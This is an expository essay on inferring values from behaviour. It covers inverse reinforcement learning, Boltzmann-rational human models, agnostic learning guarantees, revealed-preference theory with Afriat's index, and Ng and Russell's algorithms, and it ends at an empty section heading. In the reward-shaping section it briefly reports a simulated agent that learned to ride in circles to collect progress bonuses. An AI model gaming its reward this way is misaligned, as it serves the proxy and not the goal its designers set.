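# Inferring Human Values from Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning, Revealed Preference and Guarantees Without an Optimal Demonstrator

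## What it means to infer values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the area of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Economics has an older counterpart, revealed-preference analysis, which infers a person's preferences from what they chose when other options were available. The observed agent is called the demonstrator. The observer usually tries to infer a reward function, which gives each situation, or each action in it, a number for how good it is. These methods interest people who want AI systems to act on human values, partly because good reward functions are very hard to write by hand and records of ordinary behaviour are plentiful.

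A commuter can reach work by two train routes. One is direct. The other involves a change and is slightly faster, unless she misses the connection, in which case it is slower. Every morning she takes the direct train. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a choice of this kind to show how a person with limited abilities might depart from the best plan. What we can infer about the commuter's wants depends on how she makes her choice. If she always does what is best for her, she must care more about a sure arrival, or about not standing on a platform, than about the minutes she could save. But perhaps she does want to save the minutes and avoids any plan that a small mistake would ruin. In that case the direct train is a mistake by her own standards, and a friend who wanted to help would book her on the other route. Or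 she may never have looked at the timetable, in which case her choice reveals very little about what she wants.

The record of her mornings is identical in all of these stories. They differ in the assumed link between what she values and what she does, which is the human model (Skalse and Abate write "behavioural model"). *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay on the foundations of the field, points out that no kind of data contains a reward function directly, so every method for learning one has to assume such a link between the reward function and the data. No one should expect that assumption to be exactly right, because a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would, as Skalse and Abate observe, settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Some misspecification, meaning that the assumed model is false of the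 person who produced the data, is therefore normal.

### A decision problem with two states

IRL usually describes the demonstrator's circumstances as a Markov decision process (MDP):

MDP = (S, A, τ, R, γ)

S is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function τ gives the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². "Markov" means that the past affects the future only through the present state. A full definition also specifies where the process starts.

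The commuter's problem has two states, "on schedule" and "waiting". She starts on schedule, where she has two actions. The direct train brings a reward of 2 and keeps her on schedule. The route with a change brings a reward of 3, but with probability 0.4 she misses the connection and her next state is "waiting". There she can only wait, which brings a reward of 0 and puts her back on schedule. Let γ be 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short.

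A policy is a rule for acting:

π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in state s

The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it brings on average:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Always taking the direct train has the value 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. Let v be the value of always taking the route with a change. The commuter gets 3 immediately, and what follows is discounted by half. With probability 0.6 it is worth v, and with probability 0.4 she has to wait before getting v, so it is worth 0.5v. Therefore v = 3 + 0.5 × (0.6v + 0.4 × 0.5v), which gives v = 5.

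Regret is the value that a policy loses, by the true reward function, compared with the best possible policy π⋆:

regret(π) = J(π⋆) − J(π)

If the rewards above are the commuter's true rewards, her habit of taking the direct train has a regret of 5 − 4 = 1. An observer who sees only the habit knows neither the rewards nor the regret.

### Optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators

The simplest human model, and the one the earliest IRL algorithms started from, is that the demonstrator always chooses optimally. Suppose the observer applies this model to the commuter and knows every reward except r, the reward for the direct train. Always going direct is worth 2r, and it is the best policy only if 2r is at least 5. The observer concludes that the direct train is worth at least 2.5 to her, when the true figure is 2. Observing more mornings of the same kind will not correct the error, because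 it comes from the human model rather than the data.

People do make mistakes, and the field soon moved to a model that allows for them. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q⋆(s, b)), with the sum over all available actions b

Here Q⋆(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. When the commuter is on schedule, Q⋆ is 5 for the route with a change and 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 for the direct train. The coefficient β measures how precisely she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random. At β = 1 she takes the direct train, the worse route, on about 38% of mornings, and at β = 10 on fewer than 1%. At any β above zero, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Most IRL algorithms assume an optimal demonstrator, a Boltzmann-rational one, or a variant of the Boltzmann-rational one who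 gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied.

This formula may be more than a convenience. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites earlier work in which a Boltzmann policy is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can put only limited effort, fixed by β, into finding out which are good.

Doubling the coefficient β and halving every reward leaves the formula's predicted choices unchanged, so the commuter's mornings cannot show whether she cares a lot and chooses sloppily or cares little and chooses carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning a case where the observer already knows what the person wants. An observer who assumes β = 10 when the true value is 1 will interpret those 38 direct trains as a near-tie, inferring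 a gap of 0.05 between the routes when the true gap is 0.5. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, through experiments and analysis, that overestimating β was particularly damaging to the inferred reward.

A more serious limit is that the formula covers only random mistakes. No positive β makes a worse action more likely than a better one, so the model cannot account for a commuter who takes the direct train every morning against her own interest. An observer who uses it will conclude that she prefers the direct train, just as the observer who assumed she was optimal did. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do even when the reward is known, inverting the model cannot recover the correct reward from their behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise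 argues that noisy rationality leaves out many of the ways people fail to act optimally, and calls for richer models of bounded rationality. Those models will also be somewhat wrong, which raises the question of what can still be guaranteed when a learner's assumptions fail.

### Realizable and agnostic learning

Learning theory has a well-developed answer for a simpler task, classification. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a learner that sees a sample of papayas, each with its colour, its softness and a label for whether it tasted good. The learner must find a rule that predicts the taste of new papayas, and it picks this rule from a fixed collection called the hypothesis class.

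In the realizable setting, some rule in the class is exactly right. For any error ε and failure probability δ, however small, a large enough sample then lets the learner find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new papayas. Leslie Valiant introduced this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model in 1984. A class is learnable in this sense only if, for each ε and δ, the same sample size works whatever the mix of papayas in the world.

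The assumption behind it often fails. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rule that looks only at colour and softness can be right about both. The agnostic setting drops the assumption. Let η be the error of the best rule in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must now find a rule h such that

error(h) ≤ η + ε

More data can reduce ε but not η. If the best rule in the class misclassifies 12% of papayas, more data can bring an agnostic learner's guaranteed error rate down to 13% or 12.1%, but never below 12%. When the realizability assumption holds, η is zero and the two guarantees are the same.

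Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit the formal definition of agnostic learning to David Haussler's 1992 work, which recast PAC learning in terms of statistical decision theory. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie introduced the name in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), explaining that the algorithm's designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple or succinct explanation. They built on Haussler's model and added a "touchstone class", the set of rules against which the learner's rule is judged, which can differ from the set the learner picks from. The choice of touchstone class matters because a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best rule in a poor class is weak.

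Agnostic learning needs more data than realizable learning. The VC dimension d measures the richness of the class as the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. According to *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026), the best attainable error with n examples shrinks like d/n in the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the excess over η shrinks only like √(d/n), as long as η is not close to zero. Cutting the excess to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples in the agnostic setting, compared with ten times as many in the realizable setting.

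The increase in computation can be worse. Kearns and colleagues showed that agnostic learning is at least as hard as PAC learning with some examples corrupted by an adversary. They also gave evidence that it is intractable even for simple rules that require some features to be present and others absent. They still assumed that the examples are independent of one another. Their agnosticism is about what produces the labels, so it does not cover a world that changes between the sample and the test.

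The papaya setup also applies to people. Let each example be a morning, with its timetable and weather, and let the label be the route a commuter took. Suppose she takes the direct route on 38 mornings in 100 and a route with a change on the rest, with no pattern in anything the observer can see. The best rule that names one route for each morning then always names the route with a change, so its error rate η is 38%. An agnostic learner can get close to that error rate without a theory of why she chooses as she does.

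### Three things a guarantee may promise

That last guarantee concerns her choices, but not necessarily her values. A guarantee may be that the learner will predict the demonstrator's choices, perform as well as the demonstrator, or serve what the demonstrator values, and much confusion about learning from behaviour comes from conflating these claims.

Predicting the demonstrator's choices is the easiest of these to test. The observer sets some mornings aside, predicts them and counts the errors.

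Performing as well as the demonstrator looks harder, because the performance in question is value under the demonstrator's true reward function, which nobody can see. There is a way round this. A policy's occupancy measure, μ(s, a), records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted. The value of a policy depends on its behaviour only through these visits:

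J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), with the sum over all states and actions

Always going direct gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to "on schedule, direct train", and multiplying by the reward of 2 per visit gives the earlier value of 4. If a learner's policy has the same occupancy measure as the commuter's, the two policies have the same value under every possible R, including the true one. If the measures differ slightly and rewards are bounded, the values differ slightly. An observer can therefore check that the learner does about as well as the commuter by comparing their discounted visits, without knowing her rewards. This works only if her rewards depend solely on states and actions that the observer records. If she takes the direct train to be with a friend, and the learner's policy puts her in a different carriage, the recorded visits may match even though the values differ.

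The friend who books the demonstrator's ticket is trying to serve what she values, but her behaviour is not enough to determine what that is. Suppose two observers have watched her go direct every day. One thinks she wants the rewards given above and is making a mistake. The other thinks the direct train is worth 3 to her and she is choosing well. Both predict her choices perfectly, so the record of those choices favours neither observer. Either could also perform as well as she does by copying her. But the first would book the route with a change. Her reward would rise from 4 to 5 if he is right and fall from 6 to 5 if the other observer is right.

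Asking her would help, but her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires a human model too. *What is ambitious value learning?* is an essay on learning a utility function (much the same as a reward function) that captures what people care about. In the discussion under it, one commenter proposes relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go. Someone replies that this assumes people may be mistaken in everything they do but not in what they say on that subject, an assumption that could itself be false.

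How much this matters depends on what the inference is for. Much work on IRL aims at imitation, which, as the same essay notes, can at best match human performance. Skalse and Abate write that for this purpose the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help with imitation. A system meant to do better for people than they do for themselves needs their real preferences, because it has to depart from their behaviour where they go wrong.

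The distinction between predicting people's choices and finding what serves them disappears when the model of the human is correct. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, study a learner who sees what a shopper bought at various prices and has to forecast later purchases. In their basic setting, the shopper always buys the affordable bundle she likes best, and a forecast counts as correct if the predicted bundle is worth as much to her as the one she would have bought. A learner who predicts her choices therefore also finds what serves her. They also consider an agnostic version, in which a simple utility function that adds up a fixed worth per unit of each good accounts for only a fraction 1 − η of the bundles. The remaining purchases might be blunders, or they might be considered responses to something the simple function cannot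 express, such as wanting bread only when there is butter. A bound of η + ε on the forecasting error does not distinguish between the two, but someone shopping on her behalf would want to correct the blunders and respect the considered choices.

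## 1938–1982: Economists infer preferences from purchases

By the 1930s, economists had built their theory of demand on a shopper who always buys the bundle she likes best among those she can afford, though some doubted that they knew anything about what she liked. Paul Samuelson, an American economist in his early twenties, explained the problem in the journal *Economica* in 1938. Utility had once meant a psychological quantity, something like satisfaction. Economists had stopped believing in that quantity, and without it, saying that a shopper bought bread because it gave her the most utility meant only that she bought bread.

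Many of Samuelson's colleagues had replaced utility with indifference, asking how much butter a shopper would give up for another loaf of bread while feeling no worse off. Samuelson answered that introspection could not establish these rates of exchange any better than it could establish utility. Economists assumed that the shopper would give up less butter for each additional loaf, mainly because this assumption led to believable predictions about her purchases. Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases instead. As the economist Alan Isaac recounts in his lecture notes, he hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept".

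Samuelson's basic rule, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded B, she does not buy B when she could have afforded A. The rule involves only prices and purchases, so anyone with her receipts and a price list can check it.

By 1947, according to Isaac, Samuelson allowed that theories built on choices and theories built on preferences could complement each other, and later work concentrated on showing that the two were equivalent. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) describes revealed preference as a broad programme that contains several quite different theories. Samuelson's original version allowed economists to do without preferences, whereas in later versions they infer preferences from purchases. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly aims to infer preferences from behaviour.

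### Which purchases fit a utility function

The weak axiom compares bundles only two at a time, so it does not rule out every inconsistency. A shopper might choose A over B, B over C and C over A without reversing herself on any one pair. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length. Sydney Afriat gave a version in 1967 that also allows for ties, and Hal Varian named it the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) in 1982.

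Suppose a kiosk sells soup and ice cream. Write (3, 1) for three portions of soup and one of ice cream, and write prices in the same order. Let xₜ be the bundle that a customer buys on visit t, pₜ the prices on that visit, and pₜ·y the cost of a bundle y at those prices. She reveals a preference for xₜ over y if y would have cost no more than xₜ. The preference is strict if y would have cost less, since she could then have had y and something extra. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the axiom as a ban on certain cycles:

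GARP: there is no chain of purchases x₁, x₂, …, x_K in which she reveals a preference for each bundle over the next and a strict preference for x_K over x₁

The word "strict" depends on the assumption that she would always like more of something. Without some assumption of this kind, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number would fit every possible record, because a customer who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

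Afriat's theorem says that for any finite list of purchases the following conditions are equivalent:

- The purchases fit some preference ordering in which every bundle has a better one close by.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every visit, such that for all visits s and t

  uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

- The purchases fit a utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing.

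In the inequalities, uₜ is the utility of the bundle she bought on visit t, and λₜ is the utility an extra unit of money would have given her then. The bracket is the extra cost of the other bundle at that day's prices. The other bundle's utility can therefore exceed uₜ by at most λₜ times its extra cost, and if it was cheaper, its utility must be lower than uₜ.

A customer who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Utility never rises along a chain of revealed preferences, so the last bundle cannot be strictly revealed preferred to the first, because that would give it higher utility. Getting from GARP to the numbers is harder. Dziewulski and colleagues choose them one after another, which is simplest when there are no ties. Because there are no cycles, we can rank her purchases from best to worst so that each bundle ranks above every other purchase that she could have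 afforded in its place. Going down the ranking, we choose uₜ for each new bundle xₜ low enough to satisfy the inequalities that limit it from above. The remaining inequalities require that the utility uₛ of each better bundle xₛ not exceed uₜ by too much. Every better bundle cost more than xₜ on visit t, since otherwise xₜ would rank above it, so the bracket is positive and a large enough λₜ satisfies them all.

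The numbers then give a utility function:

U(x) = the smallest, over all visits t, of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ)

At xₜ, the bundle from visit t, this function equals uₜ, because the expression for that visit equals uₜ there and the inequalities ensure that no other expression is smaller. Any other bundle she could have afforded that day costs no more than xₜ, so its utility is at most uₜ, and she could not have chosen better. Each expression is a straight-line function that rises with every good, and the minimum of several such functions is always concave.

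Utility functions that rank bundles differently can explain the same purchases. Suppose our customer buys (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3) at prices (2, 1). She spends 5 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 7, so she has revealed no preference between them. With λ = 1 for both visits, the inequalities hold if both bundles have utility 0, or if either one has utility 1 and the other 0. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, her utility function is only partially identifiable. More visits at other prices could narrow the possibilities.

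Concavity is harder to rule out. Roughly, it means that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as their average. Suppose both goods cost 1, and our customer buys five soups one day and five ice creams the next. Her purchases fit the utility function soup + ice cream, which is concave and makes every way of spending 5 equally good. They also fit soup² + ice cream², under which she dislikes mixing the two. By Afriat's theorem, no finite record of purchases at fixed prices can rule out concavity if the record fits any increasing utility function. (An infinite record sometimes can.) An economist who wants to explain her purchases can therefore assume concavity without fitting them any worse. But a friend who assumed it when ordering her lunch might bring her some of each, which she would like less than five of either if the second function is the right one.

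### Afriat's efficiency index

Now take a customer who, at prices (1, 2), buys (1, 2). She pays 5. The bundle (2, 1) would have cost 4, and with the change she could have bought a third soup. On her next visit the prices are (2, 1) and she buys (2, 1), again for 5, although (1, 2) would have cost only 4. She has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other. Afriat's inequalities show the contradiction at once:

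u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂

The utility of each bundle would have to be lower than that of the other. No increasing utility function fits these two purchases.

Real records often fail in this way, and a test that people either pass or fail does not distinguish a slip from chaos. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a record fails, now called the critical cost-efficiency index. Choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count a purchase as revealing a preference for xₜ over y only if y was cheap enough:

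pₜ·y ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ

The preference is strict if the left side is smaller. Lowering e discards the comparisons in which the two bundles cost nearly the same. The index is the largest e at which the record contains no forbidden cycle. (Strictly it is a supremum, since the largest value may not exist.)

For our customer, the chosen bundle cost 5 and the rejected one 4. If e is above 0.8, then 5e is more than 4, and both strict preferences remain and contradict each other. At e = 0.8, 5e equals 4, so she reveals only a weak preference for each bundle over the other. GARP allows such ties. Her index is therefore 4/5 = 0.8.

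Dziewulski and colleagues explain that, for e equal to such a score or just below it, some strictly increasing utility function makes each purchase at least as good as anything that cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. Here the function can be the smaller of soup + 2 × ice cream and 2 × soup + ice cream. It gives both of her bundles a utility of 4, which is the most she could have got by spending 4 on either day. She spent 5, so she wasted a fifth of her money. The score can also be interpreted as showing that she overspent while trying to reach a given level of utility as cheaply as possible. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) shows that getting the most from a budget and spending the least for a given utility have exactly the same test, GARP, so we cannot tell from purchases which of the two a person is doing.

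Like the agnostic error η, the index measures how far a record lies from the best-fitting member of a class, but it measures the cost of mistakes rather than their number. The score of 0.8 is a best case because it comes from the utility function most favourable to our customer, and her real one may give a lower score. If she cared almost entirely about soup, then on the first day she paid 5 for a lunch worth little more to her than a single soup, which cost 1. Her efficiency that day would have been close to 0.2, but the index would still be 0.8.

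She may also have wasted nothing. Perhaps the first day was hot, which is why ice cream was expensive and also why she wanted two. On the cold second day she wanted soup. Her tastes depend on the weather, the record omits the weather, and what looks like a contradiction is two sensible lunches. (Bernheim and Rangel later proposed a criterion of welfare for choices that vary with circumstances in ways an observer cannot simply explain away.)

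### An experiment with 1,182 people

An experimenter can control the prices, the information and the stakes. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index in 1,182 adults from a Dutch online panel designed to be representative of Dutch speakers in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions. In each one, according to the online appendix, the person divided tokens between a blue account and a red one at an exchange rate the computer drew at random. Only one of the two accounts would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid the person for it at €0.25 a point.

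The accounts are treated as goods, like soup and ice cream. A person who dislikes risk will divide the tokens fairly evenly, and a bolder one will favour the cheaper account. Both choices are consistent with GARP, so the index does not penalise either.

Choi and colleagues report an average index of 0.881 in the 2013 working-paper version, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove all of a person's contradictions. A single bad decision can lower the score for all 25, so people did not necessarily waste 12% on every decision. An earlier, similar experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley produced an average of 0.954, even though its 50 decisions gave people more chances to contradict themselves. Within the Dutch sample, older people needed budget cuts 5.1 percentage points larger than younger people, and people on low incomes needed cuts 3.3 points larger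 than people on high incomes.

Choi and colleagues compared the scores with household wealth to test whether the index measures more than how carefully people move a mouse. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the household's finances was associated with 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. The figure was between 15% and 19% across their main specifications, and it changed little when they added controls such as past income. They interpret the score as a sign of general decision-making ability. The evidence is a correlation with a fairly wide margin of error, and managing more wealth may itself give people practice at making decisions. Still, it is some reason to think that contradictory choices in a laboratory game are related to decisions that matter.

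The average score is moderately encouraging for anyone who wants to learn what people value, because most people's choices in a simple, repeated task are not very far from those of someone maximising a utility function. The experiment does not show whether that function describes what they want. Afriat's theorem and index also do not establish how many purchases an observer needs to forecast the next one. Computer scientists took up this question of sample complexity in the 2000s.

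### Consistent and mistaken

Someone in the Dutch experiment could put every token in the blue account because blue is her lucky colour. Her choices would maximise the utility function "points in the blue account", so her consistency index would be a perfect 1. If a round offered an even chance of 50 points from blue or an even chance of 100 from red, she would take the blue option. An observer who trusted her consistency would conclude that she valued money only when it came from the blue account. Of the 1,182 actual participants, 29 put almost everything in the same account almost every time.

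Choi and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions. To look for mistakes like hers, they added to each person's record a copy with the accounts and their prices swapped. Someone who cares only about the money and its odds has no reason to treat blue differently from red, and should be as consistent in the combined record as in the original. The average consistency score fell from 0.881 in the original records to 0.733 in the combined ones. Much of the behaviour that had looked consistent was hard to reconcile with simply preferring more money at the same odds.

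This check required information beyond the choices themselves. The experimenters knew that the accounts were equally likely to pay, and they assumed that nobody really prefers the smaller prize. We seldom know as much about a real shopper. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which a buyer makes just one purchase and picks a gamble that is plainly worse than another she could afford. Her choice does not violate GARP, which only tests whether purchases contradict one another.

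More data may not help either. A person who finds a task too hard may adopt a simple rule and follow it consistently. Choi and colleagues point out that her choices may then satisfy GARP but reveal an ordering that is not her real one. The commuter who never varies her train may be doing this. Occasional inconsistencies would at least give an observer a reason to doubt that she was choosing well.

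### Choices made from duty

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1976 and published in 1977, that even a person who makes no mistakes may choose something other than what is best for her. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, summarise his argument as a distinction between three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen illustrated the last two with the example of torture, in a passage that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reproduces. If hearing that others are being tortured makes you ill, your wish to stop it is sympathy, because stopping it would make you better off. Your wish is commitment if knowing about the torture makes you feel no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act to stop it.

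Suppose a shopper pays extra for fair-trade coffee. She might do it because the thought of underpaid farmers would spoil her breakfast, so paying more makes her breakfast more enjoyable. Or she might enjoy the cheap coffee just as much but pay more because she thinks she ought to, which is a sacrifice. Her receipts are the same in both cases and satisfy GARP equally well. Purchases can also reflect habit. Someone who has bought the same coffee for twenty years without looking at the alternatives has a very consistent record, but it may have little to do with what she would prefer if she looked.

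Economists can reply that Sen reads too much into the word "preference". *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the older theory people had preferences first, perhaps for pleasure, and their choices followed. In revealed preference theory the choices come first, and the preference ordering is only a formal way of representing them. The dutiful shopper then prefers fair-trade coffee only in the sense that she buys it, and the theory does not cover her reasons. Samuelson had defended this kind of description in his 1970 Nobel lecture, several years before Sen's criticism. He pointed out that physicists describe a ball as rolling down a slope as if to minimise a certain quantity because this helps them find regularities in nature.

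This seems right as a defence of forecasting. An economist predicting how much coffee the shopper will buy next month at a higher price doesn't need to know whether she acts from sympathy or duty, so long as the motive is stable. But economists, unlike physicists, also ask what would be good for the subjects they study. If "preference" means only "what she chooses", they can't assume that the shopper is better off with what she prefers. Sen objected to this step. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, he complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done, and her actual choices.

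His objection leaves open what someone shopping on her behalf should buy. If she pays extra for fair-trade coffee out of duty, the shopper must choose between a cheaper coffee, which would serve her welfare, and the fair-trade coffee, which would serve her convictions. Many people would say that her convictions are part of what she values, in which case her purchases are a better guide to her values than to her welfare. But that is a judgement about which of her motives should count, and we could not settle it by recording more of her purchases.

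## 1998–2010: Inverse reinforcement learning and what it assumed of the demonstrator

A shopper's receipts record separate choices, each with its own prices and budget, but much of what people do makes sense only as part of a sequence. A driver changes lanes now to turn off a mile later, and an observer who judged the lane change by itself would misunderstand it. To infer what the driver wants, the observer needs a model of how present actions affect later ones. A control engineer and an economist each built a method for inferring objectives this way before computer scientists named the problem inverse reinforcement learning.

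The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal. A linear control rule corrects a deviation in proportion to its size, as a driver might steer back harder the further the car has drifted. Engineers usually began with a cost, a weighted sum of the squared deviations and squared corrections, and worked out the rule that minimised it. Kalman began with the rule and looked for weights that would make it optimal. Some rules keep a system stable but are not optimal for any cost of this form, for example because their corrections are too weak. The assumption of optimality can therefore be tested and rejected, as it can with GARP.

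The economist John Rust studied a single decision-maker in 1987. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide for each bus whether to keep the old engine, which cost more to run as its mileage rose, or pay for a replacement. Rust had the odometer readings and the replacement dates, and he wanted to infer the costs as Zurcher saw them. He assumed that Zurcher decided optimally but also noticed things that the records left out, such as a driver's complaint about a strange noise. With a convenient assumption about how these hidden influences vary, the probability of a replacement is

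P(replace) = exp(v_replace) / (exp(v_replace) + exp(v_keep))

where each v is the long-run value of an option apart from that month's hidden influences. This has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, but it implies something different for anyone who wants to help. If Zurcher replaces an engine at low mileage, an observer who thinks of him as Boltzmann-rational sees a probable mistake and might try to stop him. Rust would have concluded that Zurcher had heard the noise. The odometer readings cannot settle which of them is right.

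Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns, usually by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Russell (1998) proposed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In his definition, as Ramachandran and Amir report it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment, and must find the reward function that the agent is optimising. The definition assumes that the agent is optimising some reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also credit Russell with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

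### Ng and Russell's condition

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy π, knows how each action changes the state, and is right to think that π is optimal. Let the reward depend only on the state. If V lists the value of starting in each state and following π from there, then

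V = R + γP_π V, and so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

Here R lists the rewards, P_π is the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another under π, and I is the identity matrix.

A policy is optimal exactly when no one-step departure from it does better. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's condition from this fact. Suppose the demonstrator takes some other action a once and then returns to her policy. She collects R(s) in her present state either way, so only the value of where she goes next can differ. Her policy is optimal if, in every state and for every action a,

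P_π V ≥ P_a V

Substituting the expression for V gives a condition on the rewards alone:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

These are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that satisfies all of them, and is therefore consistent with the behaviour under the assumed human model.

Suppose a woman is in her garden (state A), goes into her house (state B) and stays there. In either place she could stay or move. Her policy gives V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ) and V(A) = R(A) + γV(B). Subtracting,

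V(B) − V(A) = (1 − γ)V(B) − R(A) = R(B) − R(A)

Going indoors and staying there are both optimal if V(B) ≥ V(A), which reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). She may love the house, or find it slightly less unpleasant than the garden. A reward of zero everywhere also fits her behaviour, because if she does not care where she is, every choice is optimal.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing, from the feasible set, a reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the margin by ten, so they put a limit R_max on the size of any reward. They also subtracted a penalty, with weight λ, to favour simple functions that are zero in most states:

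maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P_π − P_a)V](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and |R(s)| ≤ R_max

The minimum runs over the actions that the demonstrator did not take. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

For the woman in the garden, the margin is R(B) − R(A) in both states. Set R_max to 1. If λ is below 2, the programme returns 1 for the house and −1 for the garden, the most extreme values allowed. If λ is above 2, it returns zero for both. Her behaviour is the same either way, so the observer's choice of λ determines whether the programme infers strong feelings or none. Ng and Russell presented their selection rule as a heuristic, and its output should not be taken as evidence of how much she likes her garden.

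They then considered problems with too many states to list, where the observer builds the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Zero may be the only reward of this form that makes the policy optimal, so they allowed the programme to violate the inequalities in exchange for a penalty. This prevents a small departure from optimality from making the computation fail, but it gives no guarantee about the resulting reward.

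The exact condition needs the demonstrator to be optimal. If the commuter's direct train is a mistake, her true reward function violates the inequalities and lies outside the feasible set, so no rule for choosing within that set can find it. (Later researchers described feasible sets for demonstrators who are imperfect to a known degree.)

### Reward shaping

A different kind of ambiguity had turned up a year earlier, in work on training rather than inference. Engineers often add small extra rewards to guide a program towards its goal, and the program sometimes learns to collect the extras instead. A simulated cyclist with a bonus for progress towards its destination, and no penalty for moving away, learned to ride in circles. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of extra reward is always safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to every move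 from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the discounted extra rewards cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. This term is the same whatever the agent does, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and the optimal policy doesn't change.

For an engineer this is good news, but an observer trying to recover someone's reward function now has infinitely many more candidates. Let the woman's true reward be 0 for each period she starts in the garden and 1 for each she starts in the house, with γ = 0.5. Let Φ be 0 in the garden and 4 in the house. The new rewards are:

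| Move | True reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garden | 0 | 0 |
| Go into the house | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in the house | 1 | −1 |
| Go out to the garden | 1 | −3 |

From the garden, going in and staying is worth ½ + ¼ + … = 1 under the true rewards and 2 − ½ − ¼ − … = 1 under the shaped ones. Wandering in and out forever is worth ⅔ under both. But an observer who read the shaped rewards as a list of her likes would think she enjoys walking through the door and dislikes sitting in her house.

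If a demonstrator's occasional mistakes are Boltzmann-rational, observing them does not help distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it. Shaping lowers Q⋆ by the potential Φ(s) for every action available in state s, so the differences in Q⋆ between actions, and therefore the choice probabilities, stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies.

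### Abbeel and Ng: matching without identifying

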